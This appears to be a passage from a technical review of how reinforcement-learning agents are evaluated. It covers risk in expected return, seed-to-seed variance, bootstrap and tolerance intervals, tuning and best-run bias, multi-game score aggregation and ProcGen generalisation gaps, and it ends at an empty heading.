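The 2026 paper opens with the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The safe route takes 20 steps, so each trip earns 80 points. The fast route takes 10 steps and earns 90, but it passes through a crowd, and on 1% of trips someone destroys the robot. If a lost trip counts as zero, the fast route averages 0.99 × 90 ≈ 89 points per trip, which is still more than the safe route's 80.

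A destroyed robot makes no more deliveries. On the fast route, it completes 99 trips on average before its destruction, for an expected lifetime total of 99 × 90 = 8,910. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning. For a job with a fixed number of trips, the expected totals are:

| Number of trips | Fast route | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 80 |
| 22 | 1,767 | 1,760 |
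| 23 | 1,839 | 1,840 |
| 100 | 5,649 | 8,000 |
| No limit | 8,910 | no limit |

The safe route has the higher expected total if the job consists of 23 or more trips. If the job instead lasts a fixed number of steps, the fast route has the higher expected total up to about 1,900 steps, because its trips take half as long.

Baumann and colleagues present the robot as an example of non-ergodic rewards, but an expectation gives the right answer if it covers the robot's whole working life. Scoring one trip at a time is a mistake because it leaves out the deliveries lost when the robot is destroyed. The rewards on the fast route even meet the four conditions above. Every run eventually destroys the robot, which then earns nothing, so both long-run averages are zero. In the coin toss, by contrast, betting everything maximizes expected return over any number of rounds.

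If the owner can replace a destroyed robot, the score per trip is a useful measure again, as long as it includes the replacement cost. The fast route is better per trip when that cost is below about 910 points.

A test could easily miss the danger. In 100 trips on the fast route, with a fresh robot available each time, there is a 37% chance that no robot is destroyed. The evaluator would then record a return of 90 on every trip.

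### Whether the reward already accounts for risk

The 2023 paper gives the example of a self-driving car. Its policy might have a high expected return because the car arrives very quickly on half its journeys, even though it crashes on the other half. The high average doesn't help a passenger who takes only one journey.

A defender of expected return would answer that the reward function is wrong. If it subtracted as many points for a crash as the passenger thinks it should, this policy would score very low.

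That answer relies on expected utility theory, which scores each outcome by how much the person choosing values it and recommends the option with the highest mean score. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, point out that the theory applies even to a decision made only once. Nobody has to receive the average, so the theory does not need ergodicity. On this view, the coin toss shows only that money is a poor measure of value. For a player who values money by its logarithm, the bet with the highest expected utility is also a quarter of their wealth.

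Peters and Gell-Mann reject the expectation as a starting point. They argue that an average across possible outcomes matters only to a large group that shares its resources, or when it matches what happens to one individual over time. If 10,000 players of the coin toss pooled their money after every round, each would gain close to 5% per round. A player alone cannot do this and, they argue, should maximise the growth of their wealth over time. To do so, the player needs to know how gains build up but does not need a utility function.

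The two approaches often recommend the same choice. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) shows that maximising growth is equivalent to maximising expected money when gains add up, and to maximising the expected logarithm of money when gains multiply.

The growth rule and expected utility theory give different advice when someone's attitude to risk does not match logarithmic utility, because the growth rule does not account for individual risk preferences. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) compares them on the choice between a safe and a risky investment. Under expected utility theory, an investor who is twice as risk-averse as logarithmic utility implies should put half as much into the risky investment as the growth rule recommends. In the coin toss, such a player would bet about an eighth of their wealth. Toda's main criticism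 is that ergodicity economics makes too few testable predictions about people, which matters less for choosing what a machine should maximise.

The average growth rate can also be a bad guide over a limited number of rounds. Doctor and colleagues describe a choice between two processes that start with $10,000 and last three rounds. One divides the money by 1,000 every round. The other multiplies it by 10 with probability 99.99% and otherwise reduces it to practically nothing. If that remainder is small enough, the first process has the higher average growth rate, yet it is certain to leave almost nothing, while the second has a more than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million. The second process would almost certainly end in ruin too over hundreds of thousands of rounds, but episodes have a limited length.

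Expected return is therefore a sound target for an evaluator if the designers set the rewards to reflect how much they value whole outcomes, including rare disasters. Rewards such as game points and metres travelled were not chosen that way, so the median and the conditional value at risk (CVaR) should be reported alongside the mean.

### Equal returns from different behaviour

Two episodes with the same return can differ in ways that matter to a user. Flageat and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot that fetches ingredients by a different path each time. It always succeeds, but a person working beside it cannot predict where it will go. Flageat and colleagues therefore also measure how much behaviour varies, for example in how long each of a walking robot's feet touches the ground.

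Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) note in *Moments Matter* that simulated robots with equal returns can move very differently, and that a small change to a policy's parameters can make its gait unstable. They distinguish the spread of returns under one fixed policy from the spread across copies of that policy, each given one more training update on a different random batch of data. Their method predicts the first spread and penalises its extreme values, in the hope of reducing the second.

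On Walker2D, a two-legged robot, this cut the standard deviation of returns after an update from 799 to 196, with similar average returns. Predicting the distribution without the penalty raised it to 1,246. On HalfCheetah, ordinary PPO already had the lowest standard deviation, 265, and the penalty raised it to 413.

Too little variety can be a fault as well. A language model that always gives the same correct answer has the same expected return as one that gives many different correct answers. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximising expected return pushes policies towards the first kind. If pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and aᵢ is the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's mean reward, then in a simplified model of training,

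d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

Suppose a policy gives correct answer A with probability 30%, correct answer B with probability 20%, and a wrong answer with probability 50%. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0. The mean reward is 0.5, so a is 0.5 for both correct answers. The right-hand side is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05, so A gains on B although B is just as good. According to the paper, this happens even when rewards are equal, but it requires some possible answers to be worse than others. If every possible answer earned the same reward, each a would be zero and the ratio would not change.

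The proposed remedy divides each reward by how often that outcome occurs in the current batch, so common answers earn less. Sinha and colleagues added this to GRPO, a standard algorithm for training language models, and measured the share of all valid answers that the trained model produced:

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with scaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
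| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

In theory, the scaled rewards lead a policy to choose outcomes in proportion to their original rewards. With two outcomes worth 1 and 0.5, it would choose the worse one a third of the time, so its expected return would be 0.83, compared with 1 for always choosing the better one. This is worse for someone who needs one good answer, but a chemist searching for drug candidates wants many. In a simulated search with a budget of 10,000 evaluations, the method found 7,371 different molecules above a quality threshold, while an established method found 5,695.

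## How much results vary between training runs

Training the same algorithm twice on the same task with the same settings usually produces two different policies, and sometimes one works and the other fails. An evaluator can average out the variation between one policy's episodes by running more episodes, but averaging out the variation between training runs requires training more policies, which takes far more computation.

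### What the seed changes

The seed fixes the network's starting weights, the random actions the agent tries and the chance events in the simulator. Small differences between runs then grow, because each agent learns from its own experience. An agent that finds a reward early returns to collect more of it. After a few unlucky actions, another may settle on a poor strategy and never collect the data that would correct it.

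Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The most common return was about −450, some agents earned about −250, and the mean was about −425. If every agent had earned either −450 or −250, about one in eight would have earned −250, and none would have earned the mean.

Patterson and colleagues found that a small share of DQN runs failed catastrophically in nearly every environment they tried. On Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, some agents flew off and collected penalties until the time limit. On Cliff World, a few learned to jump off the cliff at the start of every episode. The algorithm produced these agents too, so dropping them as outliers, or using a summary that ignores extreme scores, such as the interquartile mean, would hide a fault that a user might care about.

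Publishing the seed makes a run easier to repeat, though not always exactly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide, warns that two runs with the same seed may still differ on a graphics processor, and that the software setting meant to prevent this can slow training and may not cover every operation. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examined such sources of randomness one at a time. But even an exact repeat would only reproduce the result for one seed. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) that the algorithm might not do as well with other seeds, and that a fixed set of seeds may happen to suit one algorithm better than another.

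### Why more test episodes don't help

In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) separated variation between training runs from variation between games played by the same policy. They trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then had every trained policy play 100 games. On Q\*bert, the scores of one policy trained with A2C, one of the three algorithms, fell into two clusters. The mean was 2,425, with a standard error of only 54, yet scores near the mean were among the rarest. On Space Invaders, two clusters appeared only when the team pooled the scores of all ten policies. In another case, all ten policies had similar score distributions, so someone who played a few games with each could have mistaken chance for a difference between seeds.

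The arithmetic shows what each kind of testing can achieve. Let σ_b be the standard deviation of true expected return between training runs, and σ_w the standard deviation of returns between episodes of one policy. With k training runs and m test episodes for each, the standard error of the algorithm's estimated mean is

√(σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(km)).

More episodes shrink only the second term. With σ_b = 10 and σ_w = 30, the standard errors are:

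| Training runs | 100 test episodes in total | 10,000 test episodes in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

Testing twenty policies from separate training runs for five episodes each gives a better estimate of the algorithm's performance than testing one policy for 10,000 episodes. An evaluator with only one training run cannot estimate the variation between runs (σ_b), and so cannot detect the error from the results.

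Extra episodes are still useful because they take little compute and give a good picture of how each policy performs. Clary and colleagues recommend running many episodes for each of a few seeds and publishing the whole distribution of scores.

### Ten identical runs that looked like two algorithms

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) made it widely known how much results vary between runs with *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They ran TRPO, a standard algorithm, ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a t-test averaged over the course of training gave a p-value of 0.0016.

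There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some will look uneven by chance. The experiment therefore shows that identical algorithms can produce such a gap, but not how often they do. That was already worrying because, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement-learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, and so had their own paper.

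An algorithm's implementation can affect its score as much as the random seed does. Henderson and colleagues also compared published implementations of the same algorithm on HalfCheetah, with networks of the same size. Three versions of TRPO averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 over five runs each. For DDPG, the averages were 4,198, 2,771 and 1,573. The algorithm's name in a results table is therefore not enough to predict its score.

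Four years later, Agarwal and colleagues showed how using few runs had affected published comparisons. They took five algorithms from the Atari 100k benchmark, which allows 100,000 steps of training in each of 26 games, and ran each one 100 times per game. Most earlier papers on the benchmark had used three or five runs. They repeatedly drew small sets from the 100 runs to see what other results those papers might have reported.

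The usual summary, an algorithm's median score across the games, varied so much between runs that some published rankings could easily have been reversed. For example, the algorithm DER may be better than OTR, although the published figures ranked OTR higher. When another algorithm, SPR, was compared with itself, the two medians could differ by 20% even with 100 runs on each side. It took about 25 runs to establish a true improvement of 25%, and about 100 to establish one of 10%. Other ways of combining scores across games need fewer runs, but three are still too few for a reliable comparison.

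### What has changed since

Reporting tools have improved more than sample sizes. Agarwal and colleagues released *rliable*, a free software library that computes intervals for benchmark scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* now includes the warning that "a single lucky seed is not evidence," and the NeurIPS conference's 2021 checklist included a question about whether authors had reported error bars.

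The main obstacle to doing more runs is computing time. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games, under the standard protocol, take over 1,000 days on a graphics processor. Jordan, White and colleagues wrote in *Position* (2024) that few researchers had adopted the stricter practices, which take more computing.

Faster simulators have made it practical to use more seeds for some tasks. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) run both the simulator and the learning algorithm on a graphics processor. Their full set of experiments, hundreds of training runs, took two weeks on one processor, and they estimate that an older simulator would have needed close to a year. They could therefore use ten seeds as standard and 20 for some tests. Training on real robots has had no such speed-up, and recent robot papers still report only one or three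 seeds.

### The bootstrap, step by step

The bootstrap uses only the runs already made to estimate how much a mean would vary if someone repeated the whole experiment. If four of five training runs score 100 and the fifth collapses and scores 0, the observed mean is 80.

1. Draw five scores at random from the five, putting each one back before the next draw. Some runs will appear more than once and others not at all.
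2. Compute the mean of the five drawn scores.
3. Repeat this many times, typically 10,000.
4. Sort the 10,000 means and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

About a third of the draws leave out the collapsed run and have a mean of 100. A few include it three times and have a mean of 40. The interval runs from 40 to 100.

Patterson and colleagues recommend this method as the default because it does not assume that scores follow a bell curve. It does assume that the runs are representative, which they were not in the PuddleWorld example. If the algorithm's true collapse rate is one in five, about a third of all five-run experiments will contain no collapse. In those experiments, the interval will be the single point 100, although the true mean is 80. Over many repetitions, the nominal 95% interval would contain the true mean only about 67%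 of the time.

Henderson and colleagues gave bootstrap intervals for four algorithms on HalfCheetah, in experiments that generally used five runs each:

| Algorithm | Mean return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 5,037 | 3,664 to 6,574 |
| ACKTR | 3,888 | 2,288 to 5,131 |
| PPO | 3,043 | 1,920 to 4,165 |
| TRPO | 1,255 | 999 to 1,464 |

The intervals show only that TRPO did worst. They leave the order of ACKTR and PPO in doubt, although the means alone would give a clear order from first to fourth. With only five runs, the bootstrap may also make these intervals too narrow.

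### A range for the mean or a range for the next run

A confidence interval gives a range that probably contains the algorithm's mean. Someone who plans to train once and use the result needs to know where a single run is likely to fall, and Patterson and colleagues recommend a tolerance interval for this. For example, a tolerance interval for 90% of runs at 95% confidence comes from a procedure that, in 95% of experiments, gives a range containing at least 90% of all the runs the algorithm could produce.

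If scores follow a bell curve, and the sample has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the two intervals are:

| Training runs | 95% confidence interval for the mean | Tolerance interval for 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 428 to 572 | 216 to 784 |
| 50 | 472 to 528 | 300 to 700 |
| 1,000 | 494 to 506 | 329 to 671 |

With more runs, the confidence interval shrinks towards a point. The tolerance interval also narrows at first, because the evaluator can estimate the spread more precisely, but it stops at the range that contains 90% of runs, here about 336 to 664. A reader who mistakes the narrow confidence band on a graph for the range of likely outcomes will underestimate how much the next training run could differ.

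A tolerance interval that doesn't assume a bell curve takes the scores at two percentiles of the sample and widens the range between them to allow for the sample's size. The widest such interval runs from the worst score to the best. An evaluator needs 46 runs to be 95% confident that this range covers 90% of future runs, or 14 to be equally confident that it covers 70%. With five runs, the confidence that the range covers 90% is only 8%, so knowing that all five scored between 400 and 600 gives very little information about how a sixth would score.

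### A hundred seeds or five

Jordan and colleagues (2024) concluded that, with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and environment, researchers should not rely on bootstrap intervals for general benchmarks. Tomilin and colleagues found that their intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and only slowly after that. These findings are compatible because the first concerns whether intervals contain the true value as often as they should, and the second concerns how wide they are.

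Checking how often confidence intervals contain the true score requires knowing that score. Jordan and colleagues therefore ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small environments and treated the results as the truth. They then drew 1,000 samples at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds. From each sample they computed bootstrap confidence intervals for each algorithm's score across all the environments, then counted how often the intervals failed to contain the true score.

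The number of seeds needed depended on how the environments and baseline scores were weighted. It was 10, 50 or 100 under the study's three weightings, and its general advice is to use 100. The weighting that needed only 10 seeds gave intervals too wide to separate the algorithms. Identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more, unless it was well ahead in every environment.

Agarwal and colleagues had found that bootstrap intervals worked well from about ten runs per game. The two teams probably disagree partly because they set different standards. Agarwal and colleagues tested 95% intervals for one algorithm at a time, using summaries that are not very sensitive to extreme scores. Jordan and colleagues used the mean, which is sensitive to them, and required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at once. They therefore divided the permitted 5% error by 112, the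 number of algorithm–environment pairs. That pushes the ends of each interval far into the tails, where a small sample has little or no data. A researcher comparing two algorithms on one task does not need so strict a correction, but has less data, since both teams used more than one environment.

Tomilin and colleagues measured how the 95% interval around the mean narrows with more seeds. They trained eight methods on eight tasks, with 20 seeds each, from their benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent must earn reward while keeping, for example, the number of collisions below a limit. Averaged over the tasks, half the interval's width was about 90% of the mean at two seeds, 40% at three and 22% at five.

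The t formula for a 95% confidence interval follows a similar pattern, giving a half-width of 9.0 standard deviations for two runs, 2.5 for three, 1.2 for five, 0.7 for ten and 0.5 for 20. The interval narrows sharply over the first few runs mostly because two or three runs give such a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

A half-width of 22% is still wide. If a method averages 500, its interval is 390 to 610, and a rival that is truly 10% better could easily score lower. The average half-width also obscures large differences between tasks. At ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on the two easiest tasks and about 30% on the three hardest, where agents occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

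On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. A researcher who stopped at three would have published a result that looked precise, with no sign in the data that more runs were needed.

The number of training runs needed to compare two algorithms depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. If that difference is d times the standard deviation of scores across runs, an ordinary significance test needs roughly 16/d² runs per algorithm for an 80% chance of detecting it. A difference of one standard deviation requires about 16 runs per algorithm, and half a standard deviation requires about 64. Five runs per algorithm are enough only if the difference is about two standard deviations or more. These figures assume that scores are normally distributed, and more runs are needed if training occasionally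 collapses.

### The best of five runs

Some papers report only their best run, or the average of their best few. Henderson and colleagues found that this was not uncommon. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the algorithm's mean. The excess grows with the number of runs:

| Training runs | Average lead of the best run over the mean, in standard deviations |
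|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Averaging the best five of ten runs reduces the excess but does not remove it. That average is still 0.74 standard deviations too high.

Picking the best of five runs biases comparisons even if every team does it, because it inflates scores more for algorithms whose results vary more. If algorithm A averages 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and algorithm B averages 95 with a standard deviation of 15, the best of five runs will average about 106 for A and 112 for B. Clary and colleagues warn that choosing by the maximum favours high variance over high expected score.

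A company that needs one good policy can legitimately train five and keep the best. Its claim then applies to that policy, or to the procedure of training five and keeping the best, which takes five times as much compute as training once. The company should still test the chosen policy again, because part of its lead may be due to luck in the first test.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the standard deviation is 10 between policies and 30 between episodes, and that each policy is tested on ten episodes. The policy with the highest score out of five will appear to be about 16 points above average, but on fresh episodes it will be only about 8 points above. More test episodes would close this gap, because the aim here is to measure how good one particular policy is.

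### Tuning budgets

Most algorithms have hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the size of each learning step. Researchers usually try several combinations and report the highest-scoring one, which is another way of picking the best of many noisy results.

Suppose a new method and an old one are equally good, their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, and the settings affect neither. The researchers try 20 combinations of settings for the new method and four for the old one, and average five runs for each combination. The highest average will overstate the new method's true mean by about 8.3 points and the old method's by about 4.6, so the new method will appear nearly 4 points better only because its designers tried more settings.

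Tuning also brings real improvements, which makes unequal tuning budgets harder to detect. Henderson and colleagues changed only the size of PPO's policy network, and its average return on Hopper fell from 2,790 to 61. Tomilin and colleagues lowered one PPO setting, which limits how far each update can change the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1. On a block-pushing task, this raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, and all three overtook a method that had been ahead of them. Without that change, the other method would have ranked above all three, however many seeds were used.

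Patterson and colleagues advise testing the same number of combinations of settings for every algorithm. If one method has a single setting and another has two, the first might be tested with six values of its setting, and the second with three values of one setting combined with two of the other. If the search is automated, each algorithm should get the same number of search rounds, training steps and seeds. This is only roughly fair, since six combinations cover one setting much more thoroughly than they cover two settings. Designers also know their own method better than its rivals. One safeguard is to compare the methods on a task for which the older method's creators have already tuned it.

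Fresh seeds remove the part of the bias that comes from luck. In the common two-stage method, the researcher tries every combination of settings on a few seeds, then runs the best one on new seeds and reports only the second set of scores. This gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen combination but, as Patterson and colleagues point out, does not show that the choice was right. If the first stage used ten runs per combination and the second used 100, the final interval will be narrow even if the first stage picked the wrong settings.

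They propose resampling the first-stage runs as in the bootstrap, picking the best combination each time, and reporting how much the winning score varies. This shows how uncertain the choice is and takes little extra computation. Correcting an inflated score still requires runs with fresh seeds, because the highest resampled mean is, on average, at least as high as the highest original mean.

### Choosing a checkpoint

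The same problem arises in choosing a checkpoint from a single training run. Echevarrieta and colleagues, whose comparison of three selection rules was discussed earlier, also measured how far performance fell during training. They divided the drop from the best policy so far to the latest one by the gap between the best policy and the average so far. If the best policy earned 1,000, the average 600 and the latest 900, the result is 0.25. A value of 0 means the latest policy is the best yet, and 1 means it is no better than average.

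Over 30 seeds of PPO, the median fall ranged from 0.02 on Lunar Lander to 0.44 on Walker2d. The more complex simulated robots generally had the larger falls. Selecting by fresh test episodes helped most where performance had dropped furthest. Leaving out ties, it won this often:

| Fall from the best policy | Against the last policy | Against the best on recent training episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 66% | 75% |
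| 0.25 to 0.75 | 95% | 88% |
| 0.75 or more | 100% | 92% |

Recent training episodes are a weak basis for choosing a policy because they mix results from several successive policies. The algorithm also used these episodes to update the policy, so they can make an update look better than it was. Choosing by recent episodes often differed little from taking the last policy, and the two rules tied in 31% of their comparisons.

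Fresh testing often beat the other two rules, but usually not by much. On a scale from 0 for the worst policy of the run to 1 for the best, the median choice was above 0.75 in 61 of 63 combinations of rule, task and stage of training. The clearest exception was early training on Ant, where the other two rules often chose poor policies. Fresh testing also added about 20% to training time. To allow for this, Echevarrieta and colleagues compared the policy it chose with the best one the agent could have reached if it had used the extra time for learning. Fresh testing still scored above 0.75 in all 21 combinations of task and stage. If performance on a task barely drops during training, the last policy is good enough. These figures come from one algorithm with tuned settings, and a less stable algorithm might gain more from testing.

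The episodes used to choose a checkpoint should not also supply its published score. If 100 checkpoints were equally good and their episode returns were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 points, the highest five-episode average would be about 112 points too high on average. Echevarrieta and colleagues tested each candidate for five episodes, then evaluated the selected checkpoints on a separate, much larger set.

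This has affected published rankings. Agarwal and colleagues found that the paper on CURL, one of the five Atari algorithms they studied, had used a scoring method that took a maximum, while DER's scores came from the end of training. CURL appeared to be better. When the team scored DER by CURL's method, its results were far above those reported for CURL, and their own 100 runs strongly supported DER as the better algorithm.

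## Combining scores across environments and testing on new ones

The disputed ranking of CURL and DER was based on one score combining 26 games. Averaging raw returns would not give a useful score, because each game has its own scale. If an agent earns about 10 points per episode in one game and about 10,000 in another, doubling its score in the first adds 10 points to the total, while a 1% gain in the second adds 100.

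### Putting games on one scale

The usual remedy on Atari is the human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score).

Random play gets a normalized score of 0 and the human gets 1. If random play earns 100 points and the human earns 1,100, an agent that earns 600 points gets a normalized score of 0.5.

Castro notes that the human reference scores come from one person, the test gamer whom DQN's developers employed for their 2015 paper. Rainbow, DQN's successor, had a median score below 3% when Toromanoff and colleagues used the human world record as the reference instead, although DQN had become famous for superhuman play in arcade games.

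The choice of reference player also determines how much each game counts. Suppose random play scores 0 in two games, algorithm A scores 10 in the first and 40 in the second, and algorithm B scores 20 in both.

| Reference player's scores | Mean for A | Mean for B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 40 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 20 and 20 | 1.25 | 1 |

Changing the reference player reversed the order of the two algorithms, even though neither played any differently. In their 2020 paper, Jordan and colleagues call this a critical flaw of averaging performance ratios. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, avoids this flaw and gives a tie here with either reference player. They also object that a ratio treats equal gains as equally hard to achieve, which the geometric mean does not fix. In a game such as Super Mario, where the score depends on completing levels, one more step of progress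 may be much harder than the one before.

### Five summaries of the same four games

Once the scores are on a common scale, there are several ways to combine them:

- The mean is the average of the games' average scores.
- The median is the middle one of those averages.
- The interquartile mean pools every run from every game, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest.
- The optimality gap is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, usually 1, so lower is better.
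- The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of one algorithm beats a run of the other on a randomly chosen game.

Suppose method A scores 1 in each of four games, and method B scores 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 12, with no variation between runs.

| Summary | Method A | Method B | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 3.4 | Whether the points come from one game or many |
| Median | 1 | 0.55 | How far scores lie from the middle |
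| Interquartile mean | 1 | 0.55 | The best and worst quarters of runs |
| Optimality gap | 0 | 0.375 | Everything above the target |
| Probability of beating the other | 75% | 25% | The size of each win |

B wins only on the mean, and only because of the fourth game, where any score above 2.5 would have been enough.

Ranking methods by the mean lets a huge score in one game make up for weak scores in the other three. That would be correct if the scores were profits in the same currency, and B would then be the better method. The optimality gap suits someone who wants human-level play in every game and doesn't value scores above that level. The probability of improvement is the same whether a method gains 1% or 100% in every game.

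The interquartile mean and the median agree here, but they can differ when there are more games. If an algorithm scores 0 in three of eight games and 1 in the other five, its median is 1, while its interquartile mean is 0.75. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean partly for this reason. It is also less biased than the median and has a narrower confidence interval for the same number of runs. On the Atari 100k benchmark, the expected median score of the algorithm SPR differed by 0.03 points with five runs and with 100, more than a third of SPR's 0.08-point lead over a rival. But the interquartile mean would not change if every score in the worst quarter fell to zero, which matters to anyone whose task resembles those games.

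When Agarwal and colleagues re-examined eight algorithms on 55 Atari games, the published rankings changed with the choice of summary. DreamerV2 and M-IQN had normalised scores above 50 in one game, James Bond, which raised their means far above their medians. The optimality gap suggested that newer algorithms, though typically better on average, did worse in the games where agents were still below human level.

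A performance profile plots the share of runs that exceed each possible score, which avoids choosing a single summary. If one algorithm's curve is higher everywhere, that algorithm is better by any reasonable summary. Agarwal and colleagues found that this rarely happens on large benchmarks. For example, a larger share of IQN's runs than Rainbow's exceeded scores of 2 and higher, but a smaller share exceeded lower scores.

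### Choosing weights with a two-player game

All five summaries give every game equal weight, so a benchmark with several versions of one task favours algorithms that are good at that task. Jordan and colleagues address this by letting an opponent choose the weights.

They first replace each score with a percentile. If a run of algorithm A beats 80% of algorithm B's runs in the same environment, it scores 0.8 relative to B. This puts scores from every environment on a scale from 0 to 1, and a gain counts for more if few of B's runs achieve it.

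They then set up a game in which one player picks an algorithm to maximize its expected percentile, and the other picks an environment and a reference algorithm to minimize it. The weights are the probabilities with which the second player picks each combination in the game's solution. A near-copy of an environment gives the second player no new way to expose a weakness, so adding copies should not help any algorithm.

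They applied this to 11 algorithms in 15 environments, four of which were variations of one pinball task, with 10,000 training runs for each combination. Two algorithms that adjust their own step size, Sarsa-Parl2 and Q-Parl2, scored 0.46 and 0.44. The next best scored 0.16, and PPO came last with 0.05. Even with that many runs, the 95% intervals separated only the top two from the rest, and did not show which of those two was better.

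PPO came last in a test of how well algorithms work without tuning, for which the experimenters drew most settings at random. They report that all 11 algorithms, including PPO, came close to the best possible performance with the right settings. The weights also depend on which algorithms are compared, so adding a twelfth could change the scores of the others.

### Choosing the games

No weighting can make up for environments that the benchmark leaves out. Atari experiments take a lot of computation, so many papers use only some of the roughly 60 games, and different papers choose different ones. Castro compared DQN and Rainbow using the interquartile mean of human-normalised scores, with five seeds per game, and found that the ranking sometimes changed dramatically depending on which games were included.

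There are more than five million ways to choose five games out of 60, so a researcher who wanted a favourable subset could probably find one. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) tested this on a different benchmark by drawing 2,000 random subsets at each of four sizes, from 10 to 20. At sizes comparable to those of earlier benchmarks, different subsets favoured different algorithms. Larger subsets agreed better with the full benchmark, but even at a size of 25, about 10% put the wrong algorithm first.

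Even without deliberate selection, a team that keeps adjusting its method until it does well on five games has fitted the method to those games. Castro recommends tuning on one set of games and comparing algorithms on another, a practice he says has become less common.

He also advises researchers to pay less attention to aggregate scores and more to individual games. An aggregate does not show which games an algorithm improves on, whether those games have anything in common, or whether the improvement depends on one setting. The best settings for an algorithm vary from game to game, so a single ranking may not carry over to a new task.

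The case for aggregates is mainly statistical, and Castro himself helped to make it as a co-author of the paper by Agarwal and colleagues. Five runs give little information about one game, but five runs in each of 26 games give 130 scores, and confidence intervals based on all of them are more reliable. If two identical algorithms were compared separately on 60 games at the 5% level, about three of the tests would show a false difference. Aggregates are also easier to read than a table of 60 means.

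Someone with a particular task in mind should look at scores on the environments most like it, and run more seeds there. Choosing a default algorithm for tasks that do not exist yet requires an aggregate score and the assumption that the benchmark resembles those tasks.

### Levels the agent has not seen

For a long time, researchers usually tested an agent in the same game it had trained on. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a program generates each level from a seed. The agent starts at the far left, has to avoid obstacles, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right. Because the program can produce any number of levels, researchers can train an agent on some and test it on others. ProcGen, a benchmark from 2020, extended the idea to 16 games.

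The standard measure is the generalisation gap, the mean return on training levels minus the mean return on unseen ones. An agent that plays at random has a gap of about zero, so a small gap does not necessarily mean that a policy is good. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, therefore compares both returns with that of random play on the same levels. Keshari trained PPO on 200 levels in each of eight ProcGen games, with six training runs per game, and tested the policies on 100 unseen levels.

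It also compared two ways of using the same trained network. The network gives a probability for each action, and the agent can either draw an action according to those probabilities or always take the most probable one. These are the mean returns on unseen levels in four of the games:

| Game | Random play | Drawing from the probabilities | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
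| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, an agent that draws its actions at random from the policy's probabilities scores five times as much as random play, while one that always takes the most probable action scores less than random play. The second agent may repeat the same mistake until time runs out, whereas random moves would eventually get it unstuck, though Keshari did not confirm that this is the cause. In Fruitbot, taking the most probable action is better. The two rules define different policies, so researchers should state which one they used when they publish a score. Keshari checked the software behind 12 earlier ProcGen projects and found that 11 tested agents on unseen levels. All 11 drew actions from the probabilities for agents of this type, but nine did not set this explicitly when testing.

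The gap in Heist is misleading without a comparison to random play. Taking the most probable action reduces the gap from 1.54 to 0.71, but that policy does worse than random play on both sets of levels, so the smaller gap does not show better generalisation. Longer training, with a different configuration, raised the return on training levels to 6.94, about twice that of random play, but the return on unseen levels was 3.00, no better than chance.

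These agents had less training than is standard, and most would probably score higher with more. The Heist result may hold beyond these agents, because Keshari notes that the benchmark's original paper also shows a return near chance on unseen Heist levels.

Testing on new levels raises the same sampling problem as testing on new seeds. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) points out that reliable conclusions need many new environments. Replaying a few levels many times is no substitute. In Keshari's comparison of two network designs on Heist, the p-value for the difference on unseen levels ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, depending only on which levels the software drew.

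### New conditions

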